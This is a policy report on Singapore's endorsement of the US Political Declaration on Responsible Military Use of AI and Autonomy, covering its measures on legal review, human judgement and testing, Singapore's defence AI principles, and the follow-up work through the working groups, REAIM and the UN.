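# Singapore's endorsement of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

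## What is the Declaration, and how did Singapore come to endorse it?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a two-page statement of how states should develop, deploy and use AI in their armed forces. The United States launched it in February 2023 and released a revised version that November. Singapore was among the first governments to endorse the revised version. The Declaration has no legal force, but states that endorse it make a public political commitment to ten measures, including legal review of new systems, training and testing.

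The Declaration covers much more than weapons. The phrase "military AI capabilities", which recurs throughout the text, also includes decision-support software, intelligence processing, recruitment and payroll, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both work on these questions for the US military, and Steene helped to develop the Declaration, so their commentary is better read as a guide to what the American drafters meant than as an outside assessment.

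### A promise without legal force

The Declaration is a public political promise, and the consequences of going back on it are diplomatic. A treaty, by contrast, creates legal duties. States usually sign it and then ratify it, and the other parties can hold a state legally responsible for breaking it. The Declaration has no ratification procedure, inspections, secretariat or withdrawal clause. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that it neither changes the endorsing states' duties under international law nor adds new ones.

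Endorsing the Declaration did not change Singapore's existing legal duties. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, would bind Singapore's forces in their use of AI even without the endorsement. Steene and Jenks note that the text refers to "applicable" international law because states have joined different treaties and so have different obligations.

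The Declaration ends with six promises by the endorsing states. In the copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, they promise to implement the measures, to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation, and to support other efforts towards responsible use. They also promise to keep meeting, to refine the measures or add to them, and to promote them to the rest of the world. Outsiders could readily check only the promise to release information, and because the Declaration says "appropriate", each government can decide how much to release.

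The United States preferred a non-binding declaration to a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the earlier talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts had held these since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A clear majority of states wanted binding rules, but the United States opposed them and argued for guidance on how existing law applies. Because the group decides by consensus, it produced little. The Declaration let the United States advance its position without consensus, since any state that disliked the text could decline to endorse it.

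Campaigners for a treaty saw the Declaration as a diversion. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The criticism has some merit, because the Declaration does not prohibit any weapon. But endorsing it does not restrict what a government can pursue elsewhere, since the last of its six undertakings is expressly without prejudice to discussions in other forums. Austria, for example, had endorsed the Declaration by mid-November 2023, and a month later the UN General Assembly passed an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons.

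### The launch in The Hague

The United States unveiled the Declaration on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea began this series of international meetings that week in The Hague. REAIM has its own outcome documents, also non-binding, which are easy to confuse with the American text. 57 governments, including China and the United States, supported the first of these, a "Call to Action". A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number at more than 60. The hosts had not invited Russia.

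Singapore co-hosted the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, with South Korea, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The summit produced a "Blueprint for Action", which more than 60 countries endorsed. The third summit's document, "Pathways to Action", had 40 endorsements by late February 2026, according to the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026), a think tank and graduate school in Singapore. Neither China nor the United States had endorsed it.

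The Declaration had much less support at first than the Call to Action. The first version largely restated principles from earlier US policy documents, and no other country publicly signed on to it, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. As late as 30 October 2023, when the *American Journal of International Law* published its note, the State Department had not announced any endorsing states.

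### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February version contained twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November text keeps ten of them, nine with altered wording and one, on giving each system explicit and well-defined uses, unchanged. It moves a practice on continued discussion among states into the closing undertakings, without its sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI. It omits the remaining practice, on nuclear weapons.

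The United States had called on states in that practice to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the November text. CNAS urged Washington to keep seeking consensus on the deleted wording, which suggests, but does not prove, that the clause had discouraged endorsements. The deletion made little practical difference to Singapore, which has no nuclear weapons and belongs to the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

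The change on human judgement matters more to a state like Singapore. The February version called for relevant personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing, deploying and using military AI. The November version kept the call for appropriate care but dropped the reference to human judgement. Steene and Jenks comment on the new wording without mentioning the old, and the reason for the cut is not public.

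The Declaration still provides for human judgement. Its preamble places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) records the same phrase in the February preamble. The measure on training still aims at "context-informed judgments" by the people who use a system or approve its use. The State Department strengthened that measure by adding that training should reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without judging it. States should therefore train users and approvers to exercise judgement, but judgement is no longer an express standard for everyone who develops, deploys or uses the technology. That is a looser requirement, though how much looser depends on what a government takes "appropriate care" to include.

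Several smaller edits also loosened the commitments. Under the February text, states were to take "effective" steps to ensure that they would use military AI "only" in line with their legal obligations. The November text changes "effective" to "appropriate" and drops "only". States were also to adopt and publish principles for military AI, but the measure no longer mentions publication. The February text called for auditable methods and data without specifying an auditor, while the November text limits auditing to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend to let outsiders inspect the methods and data. Another edit strengthened the text by adding that states should consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians.

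### When Singapore joined

Singapore was on the first public list of countries endorsing the Declaration. On 1 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 31 nations had joined the United States, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) names Singapore among them. Singapore is also on the better-known list that the U.S. State Department issued on 13 November 2023, when it launched implementation of the Declaration with 45 other governments.

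Singapore endorsed the Declaration early. Japan and Singapore were the only East or Southeast Asian states on the first list of endorsing states. South Korea and the Netherlands, the founders of REAIM, appear only on the second.

Singapore's commitment now applies to the ten-measure text launched on 13 November, but it is unclear which text Singapore first accepted. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the revised version to 9 November in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, eight days after Harris's announcement. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) likewise reports that the announcement went up on the State Department's website on 1 November and further details on the 9th. The most likely explanation is that the first endorsers had already seen the new wording, since Steene and Jenks give allies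 and partners part of the credit for the Declaration. Whether Singapore helped with the redrafting is unknown.

Published totals vary, partly because some writers count the United States as an endorser of its own Declaration and others do not. For example, Steene and Jenks give 32 for 1 November 2023, while the White House gives 31. The rest of the variation is due to more states endorsing the Declaration over time. A Pentagon news report, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, gave 47 later that month. The law firm Akin Gump, in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), gave 54 when the endorsing states first met in March 2024. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 58 by the end of 2024.

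| Date | Published total | Is the United States in the total? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 31 | No | White House |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Yes | Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 45 (46 with the United States) | No | U.S. State Department |
| Later in November 2023 | 47 | Probably | Vergun |
| March 2024 | 54 | Probably | Akin Gump |
| End of 2024 | 58 | Probably | Natorski |

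If the figure of 47 includes the United States, one more state joined within days of the launch. That state may have been the Dominican Republic, which CNAS names as an endorser but which is missing from the 13 November list.

China and Russia did not endorse the Declaration. China was willing to support some statements on military AI, as it had backed the REAIM Call to Action in the same week that the United States unveiled the Declaration. At the REAIM summit, it recommended working through the United Nations. *Military AI Governance in 2024*, by Manoj Harjani of RSIS, found that Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to have endorsed the Declaration as of January 2025. Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed REAIM's 2024 Blueprint, so general indifference to military AI is unlikely to explain why they had not endorsed the Declaration. It is unclear whether another Southeast Asian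 state has joined since.

### Who speaks for Singapore

Two ministries are mainly responsible for military AI within Singapore's government. The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) makes defence policy and oversees the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents the country at the United Nations, where much of the wider debate about military AI takes place. Within the SAF, the Digital and Intelligence Service works most closely on the subject. Singapore created it on 28 October 2022 as a fourth service alongside the army, navy and air force. It combined the SAF's existing command, communications, intelligence and cyber units, as MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes.

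MINDEF's plainest statement on the endorsement is one sentence in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2025), delivered at a roundtable on AI and defence in February 2025. Ng said Singapore had "also endorsed" the US-initiated Declaration, after mentioning Singapore's own 2021 principles for defence AI, the US-led AI Partnership for Defence and REAIM. He added that it was still unclear whether any global consensus was possible.

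Two other MINDEF speeches on the same theme do not mention the Declaration. Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, spoke at the Seoul summit about the need for early rules on military AI and discussed only REAIM. Zaqy Mohamad (2025), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, reviewed REAIM, UN talks on cybersecurity and the work of Southeast Asian defence ministers. Both spoke in Seoul, to audiences that would expect them to refer to REAIM, so the omission is only weak evidence of how much MINDEF values the Declaration.

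The foreign ministry contributed through its mission in New York. In October 2024, Berenice Low addressed the First Committee, the UN General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament and international security (Low 2024, *Statement by Ms Berenice Low, First Secretary (Political), Permanent Mission of Singapore*). Singapore belonged to the core group behind a new resolution on military AI. Low expected the resolution to "complement existing platforms", naming REAIM and the Declaration, but did not mention that Singapore had endorsed either.

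Singapore's most formal acknowledgement is a national submission to the United Nations from 2025 or later, which records that it endorsed both the REAIM Call to Action and the Declaration in 2023. The submission doesn't give a day or month, so the evidence for the exact timing still comes from American sources. Neither the SAF nor the Digital and Intelligence Service appears to have published a statement on the endorsement, although Ng described applying AI across the SAF's operations as one of that service's main priorities.

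## What did Singapore commit to on legal review, human judgement and testing?

Singapore endorsed ten measures, lettered A to J in the text that the U.S. State Department issued in November 2023. All ten begin with "States should". Under measure A, the most general, armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice. Under D, states should take steps to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks explain "unintended" with the example of a tool for screening promotions, which a military might deliberately tilt towards a specialism such as air defence. Under F, states should keep records so that their own defence personnel can audit the data and methods behind each system. The other seven measures deal with law, human judgement and testing.

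### Legal review

Under measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of military AI consistent with international law. A legal review checks whether a weapon or system would be lawful to use before it enters service. The words "such as" make legal reviews an example rather than a requirement. Steene and Jenks mention that training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations could also count. A government could therefore follow measure B without reviewing every AI system, if its other steps were good enough.

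Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds states to review the legality of all new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them in an armed conflict, according to SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm. But Singapore has not joined the treaty. In September 2023, about six weeks before it endorsed the Declaration, Singapore acceded to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and attached a statement that it "is not bound by Additional Protocol I" (United Nations, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2023).

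States outside the treaty can still review their weapons as a matter of policy. The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it, according to the entry *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The United States still has a review procedure, which SIPRI describes in a compendium of nine countries' practices.

Singapore does not appear to have published its own procedure for reviewing weapons, and it is not in SIPRI's compendium. *Australia*, an undated report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes a legal adviser who named only Australia and New Zealand as Asia-Pacific states known to review weapons. Both sources may be out of date, and a lack of published information is weak evidence that Singapore doesn't review weapons. Even states bound by Article 36 don't have to publish the results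 of their reviews, as Russia pointed out in a 2024 submission to the United Nations.

Singapore has at least taken part in discussions about how to conduct such reviews. Its experts joined those of seven other states at a meeting on autonomous weapons in Sydney in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises the meeting. Government experts spent the first day describing their national practices. The organisers found that legal review remains "far from universal" among states, so Singapore would not be unusual if it had no formal procedure.

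The evidence is better for training in the law, which Steene and Jenks accept as another appropriate step. Khng (2024), in *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng*, told a UN committee that the SAF educates its personnel in the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law. MINDEF also helped organise a workshop in February 2025 on how that law applies to lethal autonomous weapons. Officials from 16 countries attended, according to RSIS's *Asia-Pacific Consultation on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

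Measure B is weaker than Article 36 because it makes review optional, but it also covers planning and intelligence software that a lawyer might not class as a weapon or a means of warfare.

### Human judgement

No measure in the Declaration requires a human to approve each use of force. The text defines autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system "operating without further human intervention after activation", and the measures expressly cover autonomous systems. Under the Declaration, Singapore could therefore field a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself after a person activates it, as long as its use was lawful and the armed forces had followed the other measures.

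The Declaration makes humans responsible throughout a system's life. Its preamble calls for a human chain of command so that an identifiable commander is accountable for what the system does, even if nobody approved the particular action.

Under Measure C, senior officials also oversee systems with "high-consequence applications". Weapons are the only example in the text, and each government decides what else counts. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure covers development and deployment but not use. They take as their model a US directive that requires senior-level review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

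Measures E and G apply to the use of military AI. Under E, relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care, which according to Steene and Jenks includes obeying the law of armed conflict. G, on training, is more concrete because the "context-informed judgments" it is meant to produce depend on understanding a system's limits. Someone who knows where a system tends to fail is less prone to automation bias.

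Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares the Declaration with six other sets of principles and doubts that any of them clarifies how much human involvement the law requires. Phrases such as "appropriate human involvement" seem to raise as many questions as they answer. But Liivoja suspects that no more exact rule could cover all military AI, because when and how much human control is needed depends on the system and where the military uses it.

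That is a fair defence of loose wording in a text that covers everything from payroll to missiles, but it is less convincing for weapons alone. The Declaration could have included a stricter rule for a narrower class of systems, as its February 2023 version did for nuclear weapons.

### Testing and safeguards

Measures H, I and J add more to Singapore's existing legal duties than measure B does. As Liivoja notes, international humanitarian law does not expressly require military equipment to be reliable, although a commander would struggle to take proper precautions with unreliable equipment.

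Under measure H, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should design it for those uses, so testers know what to test. Under measure I, states should subject the system's safety, security and effectiveness to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating in service, states should also monitor it to check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

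Measure J deals with failures that testing did not prevent. States should have safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. These safeguards can be automatic, as in Steene and Jenks's example of space-launch vehicles with AI-enabled monitoring that can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could. J also covers harm that the law of armed conflict does not address. Liivoja observes that no rule of that law protects soldiers from friendly fire, but a system that tended to cause it would still be a problem under a measure like J.

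### How do the measures compare with Singapore's own principles?

Singapore had principles for defence AI two years before it endorsed the Declaration. Ng (2021), in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, announced them as "preliminary" and gave only the four headings: responsible, safe, reliable and robust. The Government of Singapore's *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the United Nations in 2025 or later, gives a fuller wording. The table compares that wording with the Declaration's ten measures.

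| Measure | What states should do | Closest match in Singapore's principles |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adopt and implement principles for military AI | None, though having the principles is a step towards A |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure lawful use | None |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | None |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | Reliable: design systems to minimise unintended bias |
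| E | Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care | Responsible (partial): developers and users answer for outcomes |
| F | Make methods and data auditable by defence personnel | Robust (partial): document development to support explainability |
| G | Train users and approvers, and mitigate automation bias | None |
| H | Give systems explicit, well-defined uses | Responsible: give systems well-defined intended uses |
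| I | Test throughout the life cycle and monitor self-learning systems | Reliable (partial): test to a level appropriate for the intended use |
| J | Provide safeguards against failure, such as deactivation | Safe (partial): address the risk of failure in safety-critical contexts |

The two texts match most closely on bias and defined uses, and they take a similar approach to testing. The principles contain nothing on legal review, senior oversight or operator training. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament* page describes them as informing the "development, testing, training and deployment" of AI-enabled systems, but "training" there could equally mean training models or training soldiers.

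The gap on law is smaller than it looks in the table. Singapore affirms elsewhere in its UN submission that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law throughout its life cycle, and on its foreign ministry's page that the same law applies to lethal autonomous weapons. It treats lawfulness as a background condition, much as the US and UK do in their defence principles, according to Liivoja's comparison.

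Under Singapore's "robust" principle, developers should design systems with cyber and adversarial AI threats in mind. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, for instance by altering a vehicle's appearance so that recognition software misidentifies it. The Declaration includes "security" among the things to test but does not mention such attacks. Liivoja finds Singapore's approach "quite instructive" because it treats robustness and safety as separate principles, while the other texts include them under reliability. Singapore is also more direct about responsibility, which it assigns to both developers and users.

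Singapore's four headings came before the endorsement, so the endorsement does not explain the matches. The matches more likely come from a common source, the AI principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Singapore's terminology mirrors those principles, and Steene and Jenks trace measure D directly to one of them. The wording under Singapore's headings is harder to date and may be later than 2021.

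### An illustration: the SAF's command system

A command system that the SAF upgraded in 2021 can show what the measures would involve in practice. Singapore does not appear to have published an assessment of the system against the Declaration, so this example is hypothetical. MINDEF's *SAF Harnesses Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Sharpen Sense and Strike* (2021) describes software that collects information from sensors, uses algorithms to match weapons to targets and recommends options to commanders, who then choose among them.

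*Command and conquer* (Mahmud, 2021) describes a media demonstration in which the system spotted a moving vehicle in drone footage and flagged it as a new target. In real use, an image analyst would have confirmed the target. A commander clicked a button marked "recommend", and the system offered a nearby F-15SG fighter with a bomb, already on its way to another mission, or an Apache helicopter with missiles, a little further away. A chart compared the two on mission success, impact on other missions, survivability, timeliness and use of resources. The commander chose the jet, and the system later reported that the jet had destroyed the target.

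Under measure B, Singapore should take steps to ensure that commanders use these recommendations lawfully. None of the five criteria Mahmud lists concerns civilians, although the list may be incomplete. A lawyer reviewing the system would want to know how a commander learns who is near the target before choosing between a bomb and a missile. Under the same measure, states should also consider using AI to protect civilians better, and adding an estimate of civilian harm to the chart would be one way to do this.

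The software also affects how to judge the commander afterwards. When Singapore joined the conventional-weapons treaty, it stated its understanding that commanders' compliance must be assessed on the information available to them at the time. Much of that information would come from the software in this case.

Measure G matters most when a commander clicks on an option. Lieutenant Colonel Ray Lee, whose group helped to develop the system, told Mahmud that commanders would still need to be in the decision loop, for instance to give firing orders. That is a stronger safeguard than anything in the Declaration. But a commander who picks the higher-scoring of two options within seconds may be approving a strike without really judging it. Before the upgrade, separate teams slowly pieced the picture together by hand, which gave people their own knowledge of the situation to check a proposal against.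 Training under Measure G would have to make up for that loss, for example by having commanders practise on cases where they should reject both options.

Under measure I, the SAF should test both the detection software and the recommendations, and test them again after each upgrade. There is some evidence that it does, as Janes (2023) reported that the SAF was validating a newer version, able to detect and classify objects in live drone video, during an exercise in Idaho in September 2023. Good results in Idaho would not prove that the software works equally well over a dense tropical city. The measure's provision on self-learning would apply only if the system learns in service, and nothing public indicates that it does.

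To meet measure J, the SAF would need to be able to detect when the software starts misclassifying objects, switch off its recommendations and return to manual planning. A human already gives the order to fire, which helps guard against bad recommendations, but how well this works depends on the training that measure G calls for.

### Is "appropriate" too vague?

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, and no outside body checks whether states comply with any of them. A government could decide for itself how much testing is appropriate, do that testing in secret and announce that it has complied.

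In their commentary on measures I and J, the drafters Steene and Jenks argue that testing should be more rigorous and safeguards stricter when a system's failure would have more serious consequences. A fault in payroll software leaves soldiers underpaid, while a fault in the SAF's command system could send a bomb to the wrong place. Any fixed standard would be too lax for the command system or needlessly strict for the payroll software.

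This is a good answer to the complaint about wording but not to the one about verification, because each government decides how serious a failure would be and only its own personnel need to be able to audit the system. The drafters could have kept the sliding scale and still called on states to publish how they grade their systems. Singapore's principles have the same weakness, since they provide for testing "to a level appropriate for their intended use" and Singapore does not appear to have published the levels. A treaty would not necessarily have done better, since Article 36 lets each state decide how to conduct its reviews and whether to publish them.

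### What has Singapore disclosed?

Singapore promised to release "appropriate information" on how it implements the measures. So far it has published its principles and some general statements. MINDEF published Ng's February 2025 speech mentioning the endorsement, but the speech did not describe how the SAF applies any of the ten measures. No measure-by-measure report appears to be public.

Singapore's most specific disclosures are about testing and come mainly from the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which develops and buys technology for the SAF. In March 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat said DSTA was working with industry and researchers on verification and validation frameworks for AI-enabled autonomous systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025). Verification checks that a system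 meets its specification, and validation checks that it does its job in the intended setting. The head of the SAF's AI centre, which opened in 2024, also named safe, reliable and robust AI as a key focus.

DSTA has since applied the idea to uncrewed surface vessels. In January 2026 it agreed to work with the Korean Register, a South Korean body that certifies ships, on a framework for assessing the AI-based perception algorithms these vessels use to interpret their surroundings, as MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026) reports. DSTA and the air force also planned to build autonomous behaviours on software from the American company Anduril and validate them in simulation demonstrations throughout 2026, according to Asian Military Review's *Singapore lines up Anduril and ShieldAI for advanced autonomy*.

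All this work fits measure I, but the Declaration probably did not prompt it. A military that buys autonomous vessels has its own reasons to find out whether they work, and GovInsider's account of Singapore's international commitments mentions REAIM and a UN resolution but not the Declaration. The published information describes plans and frameworks, not test results. Singapore appears to have disclosed nothing comparable on senior oversight or training against automation bias.

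## What follow-up work has there been, and what part has Singapore played?

The endorsing states promised to keep meeting, and they first did so on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, outside Washington. The State Department and the Pentagon organised this plenary with the university's Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM). According to CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, in person or online.

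Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reports that 46 of those 60 governments, counting the United States, had endorsed the Declaration and the other 14 came as observers. The Declaration had 54 endorsing states by the end of the meeting, so about eight of them did not attend, and endorsement alone doesn't show that a state was there.

The delegates, a mix of military officers and civilian officials, met behind closed doors, as Breaking Defense (2024) had reported they would. Most of what is known about the discussion comes from the organisers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into policy. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide that the United States had published in November 2023. Delegates repeatedly raised the problem of bias in data, which could lead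 a system to misidentify civilians, with deadly results.

### The three working groups

Madeline Mortelmans, then the Pentagon's acting assistant secretary for strategy, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The participating countries formed three working groups to work out how to implement it, and gave them a year to collect views from other governments before a second plenary in 2025.

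| Group | Leads | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I and J (defined uses, testing, safeguards) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F and G (appropriate care, auditability, training) |
| Oversight | Austria, later with Germany | B, C and D (lawful use, senior oversight, bias) |

At the plenary, the chairs invited all interested endorsing states to join the groups, according to CISSM. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) describes the groups as also including observer states. There appears to be no public list of members.

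West's paper is the most detailed public work connected with any of the groups. West, a Canadian specialist in national security law, wrote it to support Canada's leadership of the accountability group, with some funding from Canada's defence department. Much of it concerns the standard in measure E, "appropriate care", which is not a term in international humanitarian law. West takes the term to mean that commanders and operators should make conscious decisions about the specific case, drawing on how the system works, their training on it, what they know of the target and its surroundings, and the law.

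If the endorsing states adopted West's reading of measure E, they would restore much of what was lost when the drafters cut "human judgment" from the February 2023 version, but there is no sign that the accountability group adopted it. West also suggests that the final text avoids "human judgment" because it was meant to build consensus, and governments had argued for a decade over whether to require "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an outside scholar, not the drafters.

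The oversight group was still active in 2025. Germany (2025) confirmed in April that it was co-chairing the group, and Austria told the United Nations that year that it and Germany had been helping states share best practices and develop policies. No report by any of the three groups appears to be public.

### Is the process still active?

It is unclear whether the second plenary took place, since no public record of a plenary after the first has come to light. In January 2025, Harjani of RSIS pointed out that the endorsing states had met only once, and thought the incoming Trump administration might abandon the Declaration.

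The administration did not drop the Declaration immediately. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the United States described it as a forum for governments to discuss practical steps and reported that 58 states had endorsed it as of March. Natorski had counted the same number at the end of 2024, so support had apparently stopped growing.

UN Web TV also lists a UN side event on the follow-up work, titled *Delivering Concrete Solutions*. The description mentions exchanges between experts, shared best practices and "capacity-building", meaning help for states that lack the skills or institutions to apply the measures. The listing is undated, so it doesn't show whether the work continued after 2025.

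By autumn 2025 American diplomats were discussing military AI without mentioning the Declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee that October, does not mention it. Neither does its *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution about military AI, in which the delegation welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN", though the Declaration would have been an obvious example. These omissions suggest that the Declaration had become a lower priority, but they don't prove that the State Department had closed the process.

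The endorsements have no expiry date, so the Declaration can stay in place without any meetings. The follow-up work is less secure, because there is no secretariat to call the next plenary and some government, most likely the United States, has to organise it.

### What did Singapore do in the follow-up work?

Singapore attended the plenary and spoke there, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), held that May. Dean, a senior arms control official, called Singapore, South Korea and Japan "key, key partners" and praised their "outstanding interventions" at the meeting. He was speaking to journalists from the Asia-Pacific, so some flattery of the region's endorsing states is to be expected. The Singapore delegates' remarks are not public.

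Dean had also recently led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam for talks that covered military AI. Vietnam had not endorsed the Declaration, so the trip may have been partly meant to recruit new endorsers, though Dean did not say so.

Singapore did not lead any of the working groups, and no public document appears to name it as a member of one. In its 2025 submission to the UN, Singapore listed its endorsement of the Declaration among its international activities on military AI, but did not list any work in the groups.

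Singapore may still have taken part without announcing it. Canada led the accountability group, yet its 2025 submission mentions neither the group nor the Declaration. The process was also private by design. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, told Breaking Defense that it was valuable because it let governments discuss their difficulties with each other. If Singapore did take part, the assurance group would have been the natural place, given DSTA's work on testing autonomous vessels.

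Singapore and the United States did not present the Declaration as a bilateral project either. They reviewed their cooperation on technology in July 2024, four months after the plenary. *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024), a fact sheet from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists plans to cooperate on testing civilian AI and on adopting commercial technology for defence, but does not mention the Declaration.

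### Hosting and supporting REAIM

Singapore's part in REAIM is much better documented. In February 2024, a month before the Maryland plenary, Singapore hosted the REAIM consultations for Asia with South Korea and the Netherlands. Representatives of 15 countries discussed the difficulties of using AI in their armed forces, according to MINDEF's *Dr Ng: Singapore Endorses REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024). These consultations could reach Asian governments that had not endorsed the American text.

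At the Seoul summit that September, Ng, one of the co-hosting ministers, announced that Singapore endorsed the Blueprint for Action and urged the other governments present to do the same. He described the Blueprint as "action-oriented guidelines" that would ensure appropriate human decision-making at critical points. The Declaration's working groups were also supposed to produce practical guidance, but within six months of the Maryland meeting, REAIM had a document that governments could publicly endorse.

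MINDEF also had some connection with the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that advised on military AI. The opening pages of the commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), list MINDEF with ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, the countries that hosted the three summits. This suggests that MINDEF supported the commission in some way, but how much is unclear.

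The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was less successful. Its outcome document left out three of the commission's five core recommendations, and RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. Singapore still endorsed the document, and has now endorsed the main text from every REAIM summit. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing countries, up from the 40 RSIS counted in late February. The Philippines is the only other Southeast Asian country on the list.

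### The United Nations

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Netherlands and South Korea led the resolution, and Singapore was in the core group behind it. The General Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life and encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

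Singapore replied to that request in its UN submission, which probably dates from spring 2025, because it mentions a meeting of defence ministers that February and the Secretary-General's report came out in June. Singapore went further than the resolution and said that it would be "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group on military AI, which every UN member state could join. It wanted the group to also hear from technologists, military planners, lawyers and policy specialists.

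Singapore knew the format well, having chaired the UN's open-ended working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025. That group agreed its final report by consensus in July 2025 and also agreed to set up a permanent body to continue the work. A similar group on military AI, unlike the Declaration's working groups, would be open to China, Russia and the many smaller states that never endorsed the American text. It would probably also be slower, since states that reject a proposal would be taking part.

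Singapore was again in the core group for a follow-up UN resolution in 2025, which provided for a three-day exchange of views instead of a working group. The First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with the United States voting against (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first UN gathering on the subject, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and information exchanges. They could not agree on any of these, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Klare does not report what Singapore contributed.

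### Southeast Asia

Singapore has also worked through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In February 2025 ASEAN's defence ministers, meeting in Penang, adopted a joint statement on AI in defence. They committed to accountable and responsible use, and aimed to exchange information and best practices. Zaqy Mohamad called it the ministers' first statement on military AI.

This gave Singapore common ground with neighbours that had not endorsed the Declaration. At least as Singapore summarises them, the commitments are broader and vaguer than the Declaration's ten measures, which may have made them easier for every member to accept.

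In 2023 Singapore helped to launch an ASEAN defence centre for cybersecurity and information, which runs an annual symposium on emerging technologies, including AI. The 2025 symposium drew 300 officials and experts from 31 countries, among them China and the United States, but it focused mainly on cyber and information threats.

### Does Singapore still mention the Declaration?

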